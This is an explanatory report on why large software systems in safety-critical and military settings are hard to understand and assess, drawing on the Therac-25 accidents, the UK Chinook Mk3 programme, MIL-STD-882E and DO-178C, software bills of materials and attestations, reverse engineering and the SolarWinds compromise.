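# Software comprehension gaps in safety-critical and military systems: how to find out what a large software system will do, and how to judge whether enough is known

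## What it means to understand a software system, and why people often do not

Software controls aircraft, weapons, radiotherapy machines and power grids, but the people who build, approve and operate these systems often cannot say in advance everything the software might do. In January 2025 four US government agencies called this problem the software understanding gap, meaning the difference between the software people can build and use and the software they can understand. Whoever decides whether a system goes into service must work out what the software will do and whether anyone knows enough about that to rely on it.

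Programmers write source code, and a compiler, itself a program, translates it into an executable, the machine instructions that run. People mostly read source code, but the executable can differ from it. In the 1980s the computer scientist Ken Thompson described altering a compiler so that it added a secret way past the login check of the Unix operating system, with no trace in the source code of either the login program or the compiler. Ghormley, Amon and colleagues (2025) retell the story in *The National Need for Software Understanding*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, and hold that the most rigorous answers come from analysing the executable.

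While a program runs, it keeps values in memory, such as counters, settings and the latest sensor readings. All of those values at one moment make up its state. The program's next action depends on its state as well as the latest input, which is why a cash machine responds differently to the third wrong PIN than to the first.

A specification states what the software is supposed to do. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification fits the real need. A brake controller whose specification never mentions a jammed sensor can pass verification and still be dangerous. Leveson (2017) draws on thirty years of accident investigations and reports in *The Therac-25* to argue that nearly all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than from programmers implementing good requirements badly.

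### Two definitions

*Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025) defines software understanding as the practice of "constructing and assessing software-controlled systems" to verify that they work, safely and securely, in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the document with the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

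Ghormley and colleagues at Sandia define software understanding more narrowly, as discovering what software does and could do, by analysing the software itself, in enough depth to answer a given mission question. A mission question is a specific question about a program's behaviour whose answer bears on whether the system can do its job safely. Examples are "Under what conditions might this program switch on the microphone?" and "Does the control system have a remote kill switch?" Documentation, the developer's assurances and a good development process do not count as answers.

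So the agencies' definition includes building software well, while Sandia's covers only learning about existing software. The agencies' definition also has no natural stopping point, since nobody finishes checking a large system under all conditions. Under Sandia's definition, the analyst may stop once the mission owner (the person or body that operates the system and bears the risk of its failure) has enough evidence to make an informed decision about that risk.

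That makes the Sandia definition much more usable, but the result depends heavily on which questions are asked, because the analysis leaves out any behaviour nobody thought to ask about. Ghormley and colleagues describe officials who have learned to narrow their questions until the available tools can answer them. Such an official could satisfy the definition while remaining ignorant of what matters. The amount of work also depends on the question. Someone screening for malicious code can reject a program at the first bad finding, while someone vouching for its safety has to find everything relevant.

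### Who fails to understand what

People use "the gap" for at least three different shortfalls, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

Engineers may be unable to predict what their own system will do. According to CISA, twelve F-22 fighters were flying from Hawaii to Japan in 2007 when crossing the International Date Line crashed an on-board computer and took down navigation, fuel and communication systems. The agencies describe the gap as manufacturers building software that outstrips their ability to understand it.

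Assessors, the people other than the developer who judge whether a system is fit for service, may be unable to check it. Ghormley and colleagues reproduce a request from a mission owner who wanted several connected commercial applications cleared of vulnerabilities, malware and backdoors in under a week. They estimate that a complete assessment of that scope would take several experts more than a year and still not come close to a guarantee.

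Even experts with months to study a program may not find out everything it can do. NASA engineers spent ten months on the throttle control of Toyota cars after complaints of sudden acceleration, analysed more than 280,000 lines of code, and found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle dangerously. Experts in later lawsuits reported that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the program's continuously running tasks, and that the driver could then lose control of the throttle. Ghormley and colleagues treat this as a fault that NASA missed. The passage they quote shows what the software could do, but not that it caused a particular crash.

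Operators may not know what the system will do next, even when its engineers do. Leveson reviewed several newer safety-critical interfaces and found some that let an operator switch off alarms and then did not show that they were off. The designers of such a system can explain how it works, but an operator on the next shift would still expect the alarms to sound. Giving an assessor the source code would not help that operator.

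### Why software is hard to understand

Some of the difficulty is that even small programs have too many possible states to check one by one. A 32-bit variable, which typically stores a whole number, can hold 2³² different values, or about 4.3 billion. A machine that checked a billion values a second would get through them in under five seconds. Two such variables have 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take the same machine about 585 years. A tiny program with ten such variables has 2³²⁰ combinations, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because a real program never reaches most of these states and behaves the same way in many of the rest. But working out which states it can reach, and where its behaviour changes, is a large part of understanding it.

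Engineers in other fields can avoid checking huge numbers of cases by interpolating. If a bridge holds a light truck and a heavy one, it will hold a truck of middling weight. Interpolation is not reliable for software, because changing one character or bit can send a program down an entirely different path. In Sandia's example, a login screen rejects "Aardvark" and "Zythophile" but accepts exactly one string that falls between them alphabetically. Testing is limited for the same reason. Because behaviour depends on state, an analyst also has to consider sequences of inputs as well as single ones.

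Ghormley and colleagues quote the software engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that no two parts of a program are alike, because programmers merge similar parts into one. A reader therefore finds few repeated elements to learn once and recognise later. The parts also interact, and those that run at the same time and share memory can affect one another in an order that nobody expected.

The people who write the code usually don't maintain or run it, which makes these problems harder to manage. In 1994 the US defence secretary, William Perry, directed the Pentagon away from military specifications and towards commercial standards, expecting lower costs and better reliability. Commercial developers assemble products from libraries that other people wrote. When a critical flaw was discovered in the Log4j library, about 200,000 applications were using it.

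Software also stays in use after the people who wrote it have left or forgotten how it works. Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension* (2018), cite staff turnover of 20 to 35 percent in IT companies. Two developers they interviewed had led projects to rebuild old systems that had little or no documentation, and said their teams spent over 90 percent of their time working out what the existing code did. Vendors also release frequent updates, some of which install silently, so a careful analysis may describe a version that is no longer in use.

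### How programmers come to understand code

Psychologists and software researchers study this work under the name program comprehension. They suppose that a programmer builds a mental model of how the code works that is good enough to predict what a change would do. A programmer reading top-down guesses what a piece of code is for, then looks for details that confirm or refute the guess. A programmer reading bottom-up goes through individual statements and gradually groups them into larger units. *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) summarises eye-tracking and brain-imaging studies which suggest that experts rely more on top-down reading and novices on bottom-up. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) reviews observations of professionals at work, which show a messier process in which developers move back and forth between parts of the system and levels of detail,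 and build up a layered model over time. Top-down reading is fast but presumably risky, because a reader who is sure what the code does may not look at the lines that do something else.

The best measurement of how much time developers spend understanding software comes from Xia and colleagues. They used software to record developers' computer activity at two Chinese outsourcing companies, and analysed 3,148 working hours from 78 professionals on seven projects. The software logged activity in browsers and document editors as well as in programming tools, and the researchers sorted it by type. Comprehension took 57.6 percent of the time, navigation 24 percent and editing code 5 percent. Senior developers spent a smaller share of their time on comprehension than junior ones, and projects in maintenance needed more of it than projects still in development.

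The method infers thought from behaviour such as mouse movements over text, and the participants were volunteers, so the decimal places in its result mean little. Still, this is much stronger evidence than what came before. An earlier study by Minelli and colleagues estimated 70 percent, but three doctoral students supplied more than 85 percent of its data.

Xia's team also replayed 200 sessions in which a developer had spent more than twenty minutes trying to understand something. Missing or insufficient comments played a part in 46 percent of them, missing or ambiguous documents in 40 percent and meaningless names in 38 percent. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) reviews a study that observed and interviewed 28 professional developers and surveyed another 1,477. The developers trusted source code more than documentation and preferred basic tools such as text editors to tools built for comprehension.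 *Put The Code Back in Code Comprehension Study* reports that code length correlates heavily with earlier measures of comprehension, so length may explain part of the earlier findings about what makes code hard to read.

The time people spend trying to understand code does not show how well they understand it. Qiao and colleagues measured comprehension directly by having 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first unaided and then with the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. After each task, the students answered questions about the code they had just changed. With Copilot, they worked about twice as fast, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2. Their comprehension scores were 52 percent without Copilot and 48 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

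The sample is small, and every student used Copilot second, when they already knew the application, which if anything should have raised the later score. Both scores are strikingly low. The students were capable and had just modified a program thousands of times smaller than the software in a modern car, yet they could answer only about half the questions about it.

### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died from their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

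The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it used an electron beam, which magnets spread to a safe strength. For deeper ones it drove a beam roughly a hundred times stronger into a target to make X-rays, and a filter then evened them out and greatly weakened them. A rotating turntable carried the equipment for both modes. The obvious danger was that the strong beam would come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

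On an earlier model, the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks (devices that keep the beam off while something is out of place) prevented this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. A single programmer had written that software over several years, building on code from an even older machine. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded any programming errors that remained after testing. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification.

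A timing fault caused two of the accidents. The computer ran several tasks concurrently, and they communicated through shared memory.

1. The operator typed a prescription and moved the cursor to the bottom line of the screen. The keyboard task marked the entry as complete.
2. The setup task looked up the beam settings for the chosen mode and began to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds.
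3. During the wait, the program looked for corrections only while a certain flag in memory was set, and a delay routine cleared that flag at the end of its first pass. The program missed any correction after that.
4. If the operator went back, changed "X-ray" to "electron" and returned to the bottom line within the eight seconds, the screen showed the new mode and the beam kept the old settings.
5. A separate task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position. No part of the program compared the turntable with the beam.

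Well before anyone knew this, hospitals had been asking AECL whether the Therac-25 could overdose a patient. After the first accident, in Georgia, the company's engineers told the hospital's physicist that the failure he had in mind was impossible. After the second, in Ontario, they could not reproduce the problem, suspected a faulty switch, changed it, and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious injury, AECL's technical support supervisor replied on 24 February 1986 that neither an operator's mistake nor "any malfunction of the Therac-25" could have caused it, and gave two pages of technical reasons. Ghormley and colleagues present this letter as the developers' view. It came from a support supervisor, but AECL's engineers were giving hospitals much the same answer.

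Less than a month later, on 21 March, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" instead of "e", quickly corrected it and turned on the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain, and a dose reading far below what she had requested. Harmless stoppages were common; a therapist at another clinic reported about forty dose-rate malfunctions on some days. So she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again. He had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. He died five months later.

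AECL's engineers ran tests for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and another patient received a fatal dose.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then sat down with the operator and repeated her keystrokes until the error message came up again. AECL's own engineer could not produce the fault until Hager explained that he had to type fast. The people who knew the design had evidently been testing the machine too slowly, and someone who knew how it was used in practice had to find the condition.

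The Therac-20 had the same error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to practise on that machine, and he traced this to their unorthodox ways of editing the screen. The protective circuits kept the beam off every time, so the error that killed people on the Therac-25 was only a nuisance on the Therac-20. This is why Leveson says that nobody can judge the safety of software apart from the system around it.

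In January 1987 a different fault injured a patient at Yakima. The program checked the turntable only if a one-byte variable was not zero. It added one to the variable on every pass through a setup routine, several hundred times per treatment. A byte can't hold a number above 255, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed the "set" button while the variable was zero, and the beam came on at full energy with no target in place. The repair was to set the variable to a fixed nonzero number.

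The regulators were in little better position than the hospitals to understand the software. The US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the machine to be sold on the basis of a notification that it was substantially equivalent to existing products. When the agency investigated after Tyler, its reviewers complained that AECL seemed to have neither proper software specifications nor a test plan. The users asked for the source code, but AECL refused to provide it. In February 1987 an FDA director wrote that his staff could not possibly find all the ways the software might fail, and that he was not convinced all the faults had been found.

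Leveson and Turner point out that the case is unusual because few computer-related accidents involve coding errors. They also warn against treating the two bugs as the cause, because the basic mistake was building a machine that depended on its software for safety. AECL eventually corrected the code and also reduced this dependence by adding a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shuts off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation, whatever the software is doing.

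## Deciding what must be known, and getting the code and documents

When hospitals asked AECL whether the Therac-25 could overdose a patient, engineers who believed it impossible had no particular place to look. A narrower question, such as under what conditions the full-strength beam can come on while the turntable is in the wrong position, would have sent them to the code. Answering it requires finding every instruction that sets the beam and every instruction that moves the turntable, then checking whether anything keeps the two in step, which nothing did in the accidents at Tyler.

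### Turning a worry into questions

Ghormley and colleagues say that any analysis needs a piece of software and a specific question. Some of their sample mission questions are about hidden triggers, such as whether a program's behaviour depends on the date or whether guidance software acts differently in different parts of the world. Some are about control, such as whether any input could make the decision logic lock up and which sensors determine what a given motor or valve does. Many are about data, such as which systems the program might contact and which files it could send out.

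Their appendix gives no method for getting from "is it safe?" to questions like these. Safety engineers do this by starting from the harm and working backwards. For example, "people on the ground die" becomes "the aircraft descends where people are standing", and then "the software orders that descent or fails to stop it". The analyst can then ask under what conditions this happens. The Pentagon's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, requires programmes to look for hazards (conditions that could lead to death, injury or damage) in the hardware, the software, the operating environment and the interfaces, including those with people. They must also consider accident records and lessons from similar systems.

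Working from hazards makes it harder to trim the questions to fit the available tools, because the questions are listed before anyone chooses a tool. But this approach misses questions about hazards that nobody imagined.

Ghormley and colleagues also list four questions that existing methods answer, at least partly. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs and can find one that crashes it. Antivirus software looks for things that somebody has seen before and judged to be bad. Acceptance tests show whether the program does what its designer intended with particular inputs in a particular environment. A signature check shows whether anyone has altered the file since its developer signed it. Even with all four results, a mission owner still doesn't know when the aircraft might descend onto people.

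### Finding one fault or finding every behaviour

An assessor who vouches for a system has to keep searching after the first bad finding. A malware screener can stop there, and so can a US Cyber Command team that needs only one exploitable weakness to get into an adversary's system.

The kind of work needed to answer a question can depend on the answer. An analyst can show that a program has a backdoor by finding one, but showing that it has none means ruling out a backdoor everywhere in the program, including in suppliers' components and in any code that the tools failed to process. A report that three weeks of searching found nothing is therefore weak evidence that there is no backdoor, and weaker still if it doesn't list what the analysts left unexamined.

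Ghormley and colleagues acknowledge that existing techniques can find behaviours that are present in a program but can rarely prove that others are absent, unless its developers designed it to be easy to analyse. They add that perfect automated answers to every question about every program are mathematically impossible.

Changing the system sometimes takes less work than finishing the search. If an aircraft has no microphone, nobody has to find every condition under which its software might switch one on. AECL's hardware interlock similarly reduced the need for a complete search.

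### How standards set the depth of scrutiny

Few programmes can fully answer every question, so standards direct the most effort to the software that could do the most harm. MIL-STD-882 is the main such standard for US military systems. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists the version dated 27 September 2023 as current. The rules described here come from the 2012 text, which that version amends. In Pentagon slides from October 2024, DeLuca reported that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and described plans for a MIL-STD-882F if the responsible bodies approved it.

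For most hazards, the standard combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Harm is catastrophic if it includes a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical harm includes permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal harm covers injuries that lead to lost working days, and negligible harm is anything less.

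For software, the standard combines severity with the software's degree of control over the hardware, instead of with probability. Each combination gives a criticality index from 1 to 5. According to the standard, estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and historical data cannot supply the figure because most software is specific to one application.

| The software's degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
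|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can reliably step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards, or an operator acting on its display, have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: another party must complete its commands, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding harm does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
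| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. Index 2 requires the same except for code analysis, and index 3 also leaves out design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety work once engineers have confirmed the classification. Some software that could contribute to deaths falls under index 2, so a programme can meet the minimum requirements for it without analysing the code.

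A programme may also leave the work undone and still put the system into service, but someone must accept the missing knowledge as a risk. If the index 1 tasks are incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the programme manager must decide whether to pay for the tasks or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

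*MIL-STD-882E* is less definite about how to do the work. It names "analysis of code" but doesn't specify a method, so this could mean a few days of reading or a long programme of formal proof. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly criticises the standard for doing little to define which measures suit which level of risk. The US Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities published a separate guide to the tasks, *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

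Civil aviation uses DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. The standard assigns software one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft and the people aboard.

| DO-178C level | Worst effect of failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives that require independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
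| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Independence usually means that someone other than the person who produced an item must check it. The levels also differ in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

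The two schemes account for backups at different stages. MIL-STD-882 counts them in the table, through the degree of control. Under the civil system, engineers consider them earlier, when they work out what a failure could lead to, and the resulting severity sets the level. DO-178C is also much more specific about the evidence, since developers have to trace requirements through to code and tests. The military index and the civil level both specify an amount of work rather than a failure rate, so a team can finish all the work without knowing how often the software will fail.

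### An invented aircraft

To illustrate the classification, suppose a military service wants an uncrewed aircraft to carry supplies to remote posts. The aircraft is heavy enough to kill people on the ground if it crashes. Its software has 800,000 lines of code. Suppliers wrote 450,000 of them, including the operating system and the radio software. A learned component, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules, uses camera images to pick a clear place to land. The service will tolerate at most one catastrophic software failure per 10 million flight hours.

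| Function of the invented aircraft | Worst harm | Degree of control | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the aircraft stable | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |
| Choosing a landing site with no operator in contact | Catastrophic | Autonomous | 1 |
| Choosing a landing site when an operator has time to refuse it | Catastrophic | Semi-autonomous | 1 |
| Choosing a landing site when an operator must approve it and several independent sensors check for people | Catastrophic | Redundant | 2 |
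| Logging engine wear for mechanics to consult | Marginal | Influential | 4 |
| Recording video of the cargo | None | No safety impact | 5 |

Adding several independent safeguards reduces the required work, but giving the operator a veto does not, because the top two categories both give index 1 when the harm is catastrophic. If a supplier refuses to hand over its code, a redesign that adds such safeguards may therefore be more practical than an analysis.

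The video recorder's index of 5 rests on an assumption. If the recorder shares a processor and memory with the flight controls, a fault in it might corrupt them, and it would no longer be harmless. "Can the video software write to memory that the flight controls use?" is therefore a mission question, and an assessor has to answer it before accepting the classification. Others for this aircraft might be:

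- Under what conditions can the software cut power to the motors in flight?
- Which sensors and messages can affect the choice of landing site, and what happens if they disagree?
- Does any supplier's component act on the date, the aircraft's position or a message from outside?

All of these require the analyst to find everything relevant. The standard is poorly suited to the question about landing sites. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for people in US defence procurement, includes autonomy and artificial intelligence among the hazard sources that programmes must assess. But a neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. What the network accepts as a clear landing site depends on values produced by training, so analysing the code, as index 1 requires, would reveal little about that choice.

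The failure limit is a separate requirement. Under civil guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure condition is acceptable if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. The invented limit of once in 10 million hours is a hundred times looser, but it is still very hard to check, because fifty aircraft each flying 1,000 hours a year would need 200 years to accumulate 10 million hours.

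### What the assessor needs to obtain

The index 1 functions require analysis of the code, which the assessor can't do properly with only an executable and a user manual. Most obviously, the assessor needs the source code, for the suppliers' parts as well as the main developer's. *MIL-STD-882E* counts commercial and reused components as software, so ready-made parts are not exempt.

The assessor also needs the exact compiler, its settings, the libraries and the scripts that assemble the program. With these, the assessor can rebuild the executable and compare it with the one on the aircraft. If every bit matches, the source code under review belongs to the program that will fly, but if the two differ, the assessor may be studying the wrong version. A match does not rule out a corrupted compiler of the kind Thompson described, because it would add the same backdoor to both executables.

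Design records explain what the code should do and why. Without the requirements, an assessor can establish that the aircraft descends when two altitude sensors disagree, but can't tell whether anyone intended that. Hazard analyses and records of failed tests show where the developers found problems. For the landing-site detector, the equivalent material includes the training images, their labels and the trained values.

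Some of the reasons were probably never written down, but the original engineers can explain why a delay lasts eight seconds or why a strange-looking check exists. They can also be confidently wrong, as AECL's engineers were, so an assessor should use their explanations to decide where to look and then check the software.

Whether the customer can get any of this depends largely on data rights, the legal permissions to use, copy, change and share technical material. Under the Pentagon's long-standing procurement rules, those rights depend mainly on who paid for development. The government gets unlimited rights in software it funded entirely. If it paid part of the cost, it usually gets "government purpose rights", which let it use the software and share it with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial purposes. It gets much narrower rights in software developed at private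 expense. Commercial products generally come with the seller's ordinary licence, often without source code.

A right to use the code is of little help if the contract doesn't require the developer to deliver it. *MIL-STD-882E* gives the government access to a programme's hazard log, and government purpose rights in the log and in the studies and test data behind it. These rights are useful, but they don't include delivery of the source code and build tools. The standard's detailed tasks, including the task of passing safety requirements down to subcontractors, apply only if the contract names them. The customer has most leverage before signing, when the developer still wants the sale.

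### The Chinook Mk3

Britain's Ministry of Defence left this out of a contract for Chinook helicopters. In July 1995 it decided that eight of the 14 Chinooks it was buying from Boeing should have longer range, night vision sensors and better navigation. According to the National Audit Office (2004), which examines government spending for Parliament, the eight were planned to cost £259 million and were originally due to enter service in November 1998.

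The new displays would not fit in the existing cockpit. Dutch Chinooks had a fully digital cockpit, but the programme could not afford it, so the ministry chose a hybrid of old analogue instruments and new digital systems. The ministry expected to argue that the hybrid was safe because its systems resembled the Dutch ones, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the avionics code and documents against British defence standards.

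Boeing had delivered all eight Chinooks by December 2001, and they met or exceeded the contract's requirements. But no other Chinook had the same cockpit, so the argument from similarity failed and the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met its standards. It restricted the helicopters to flying above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and only where the pilot could fly by looking outside without relying on the displays. Under these restrictions, they could be used only for limited flight trials.

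By 2004 one of the main avionics contractors was willing to give access to some of its software data. The audit office warned that the analysis would be slow and expensive and might still fail, because the older software did not suit the techniques needed to confirm that its design was sound. It estimated that getting a helicopter at least as capable as the standard model by mid-2007 would cost about another £127 million.

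The ministry pursued a technical solution called Fix to Field but cancelled it in March 2007, when it urgently needed helicopters in Afghanistan. It decided instead to convert the eight to roughly the standard of its ordinary Chinooks. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence: Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008) put the total at about £422 million and found that the ministry had made the decision without the detailed analysis usual for such an investment. FlightGlobal reported that the auditors considered Fix to Field £85 million more expensive but technically mature and affordable. It also reported that deliveries of the converted helicopters would run from mid-2009 through 2010.

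In UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009), Edward Leigh, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, said that the "appalling decision" to buy the Chinook Mk3 helicopters without securing access to the source code had hampered the programme from the start. The committee linked the programme's delay to a shortage of helicopters in Afghanistan, which forced troops to make more dangerous journeys by road. The defence equipment minister, Quentin Davies, accepted the criticism in the Ministry of Defence's *MoD response to PAC report on Chinook MK3 helicopters* (2009).

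The auditors' 2004 account is more complicated and, on the evidence, more convincing. The ministry needed access to the code, but it had also chosen a unique cockpit and relied on evidence from a different one, and the analysts might have been unable to verify the code even with access. The software did not cause the whole increase in cost. The original contract had delivered only 55 of the 100 "essential elements" in the requirement, and the £422 million included night-flying equipment for other Chinooks. The ministry grounded the helicopters because it couldn't demonstrate that they were safe, and none of these facts shows that the software was dangerous.

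### Bills of materials, signatures and attestations

Customers who can't get the code often accept other assurances. CISA and its partner agencies consider these useful but insufficient for national security systems and critical infrastructure.

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. When researchers find a flaw in a library such as Log4j, an operator with an accurate list can quickly check which systems contain it. The list does not show what a component does or whether the program uses the flawed part of it. The agencies also report that vendors omit components or describe them vaguely, so evaluators skip critical items. Ghormley and colleagues include a tool for checking bills of materials against industrial control software among their research priorities, which suggests that customers often have to take the list on trust.

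A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since someone with a particular secret key signed it. The developer's computer reduces the file to a short value called a hash, which almost certainly changes if even one bit of the file does, and signs the hash with the secret key. The customer recalculates the hash and checks the signature against it with the matching public key. This detects changes made on the way to the customer, but the signature is also valid if the program was faulty or sabotaged before it was signed. The software company SolarWinds unknowingly shipped signed software containing a backdoor.

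An attestation is a developer's statement about its own work, usually that it followed certain practices. The customer can hold the developer to it, and a developer that can't truthfully sign may have to improve. But an attestation doesn't show what the program does, because a developer can follow every listed practice and still write a timing fault like the Therac-25's. The agencies urge manufacturers to have a trusted third party attest to their practices, which would make a false statement less likely but would still describe only how the developer worked.

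On 23 January 2026 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rescinded two memoranda, M-22-18 and M-23-16, that had required federal agencies to collect a standard attestation form from software producers before using certain products. OMB's reasons, quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026), were that the old rules imposed "unproven and burdensome" processes that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and that they neglected insecure hardware. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that the replacement, M-26-05, lets each agency set requirements to suit its own risks. Agencies may still use the form, and may choose whether to ask for a bill of materials, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026).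 The firm expects the change to create more uncertainty for sellers.

Steve Lipner, who directs the industry group SAFECode, disputes the claim about the burden. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, he argues that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and produce the supporting records in its normal work. SAFECode objected mainly that the form covered only some of the practices in the government's secure development framework.

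When the form disappears, assessors lose little direct knowledge of how a program behaves, because the form contained little about it. The loss of bargaining power may matter more, since a small agency now has to negotiate for assurances that every supplier previously had to give. Agencies are now free to ask for better evidence, including source code, build tools and test records, but they will have to write those demands into their contracts.

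## Reading unfamiliar code and working back from the executable

An assessor who has obtained the code still has to find the parts that matter. One person reading 200 lines an hour, a plausible pace for careful reading, would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to read the invented aircraft's 800,000 lines once. Most of those lines are irrelevant to any given mission question, so analysts start from the question and try to find the relevant lines while reading as little else as possible.

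### From a dangerous action back to its causes

To find out whether the aircraft could land on people, the analyst first maps which programs run on which processor, what each one is for and how they exchange data. In 2024, auditors from the security firm Quarkslab examined PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70 percent of websites. Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues write that the team likewise first had to familiarise itself with the project's structure.

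The analyst then traces calls between functions, the blocks of instructions that make up a program. A tool can list the callers of any function. The analyst starts from the command that begins a landing and works back through its callers to the function that determines whether to land. The tool's list may be incomplete because some programs select which function to call only while running.

Next, the analyst follows the data. If the decision depends on a stored count of the people the camera sees, the analyst looks for every instruction that can change that count. One instruction might store the count from the latest image, while another, in code that handles camera failures, stores −1 to mean "no picture". The code that stores the count and the code that uses it may come from different suppliers, who may not know each other's assumptions.

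This suggests that the aircraft treats the site as empty when the camera fails. Some other check might still prevent the landing, so the analyst disconnects the camera on a test bench and runs the software. If the software does not command a landing, the analyst has overlooked a check and needs to find out whether it always works. If the software does command a landing, the analyst has confirmed one dangerous fault but still has to examine the other paths through the code that lead to a landing.

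Experts seem to work in much the same order. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed and observed 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does from its executable, without the developer's help. The engineers began with an overview, scanned the parts that looked relevant, and then ran focused experiments. They mostly read code in the first two phases and ran it in the third. The study doesn't measure how often they were right.

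### What compiling removes

In the programming language C, the function that decides whether to land might look like this:

```c
struct site { int people_seen; int slope_deg; };

/* never land on people */
int may_land(struct site *s) {
    if (s->people_seen > 0) return 0;
    return s->slope_deg < 10;
}
```

It returns 0, meaning "no", if the camera has seen anyone. Otherwise it allows a landing if the slope is less than 10 degrees. A compiler turns the function into a short run of bytes, and a disassembler translates those bytes into readable machine instructions:

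```
401130  xor   eax, eax
401132  cmp   dword ptr [rdi], 0
401135  jg    40113e
401137  cmp   dword ptr [rdi+4], 9
40113b  setle al
40113e  ret
```

The numbers on the left are addresses in memory. The program sets its answer to 0, compares a stored number with 0, and jumps to the end if that number is greater. Otherwise it compares the next stored number with 9 and sets the answer to 1 if the number is no larger. A decompiler goes a step further and reconstructs something like the original C:

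```c
int sub_401130(int *a1) {
    if (a1[0] > 0) return 0;
    return a1[1] <= 9;
}
```

The decompiled code keeps the logic, although "less than 10" has become "at most 9", which is equivalent for whole numbers. The original names and the comment are gone, and nothing shows that the two numbers describe a landing site. The decompiler made up the name `sub_401130` from the function's address. The analyst can still see that −1 would pass the first check, but has to trace the value back to the camera to learn that it is a count of people.

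The job is harder than such a short function suggests. Compilers also copy small functions into larger ones, rearrange instructions and remove code they can show has no effect. The disassembler may have to guess which bytes are instructions and which are data, and a wrong guess can make it miss a function or report one that doesn't exist.

Zhibo Liu and Shuai Wang tested four popular C decompilers in *How Far We Have Come* (2020). They found 1,423 test programs that made a decompiler produce wrong output, and traced errors in two open-source decompilers to 13 bugs. They still concluded that researchers had been too pessimistic about decompilers, although inferring data types remained a weakness. Liu and Wang were looking for programs that would cause errors, so their count doesn't measure how often decompilers fail on ordinary software. But an analyst who bases an important conclusion on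 decompiled code should check the machine instructions too.

### SolarWinds

Ghormley and colleagues warn assessors against ignoring the executable when they have readable source code, because source code represents only what the developers intended the executable to do.

SolarWinds sold Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. Intruders got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished product, and inserted a backdoor while Orion was compiling. Unaware of the backdoor, SolarWinds signed the executable. From March 2020, more than 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, installed it as a routine update. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

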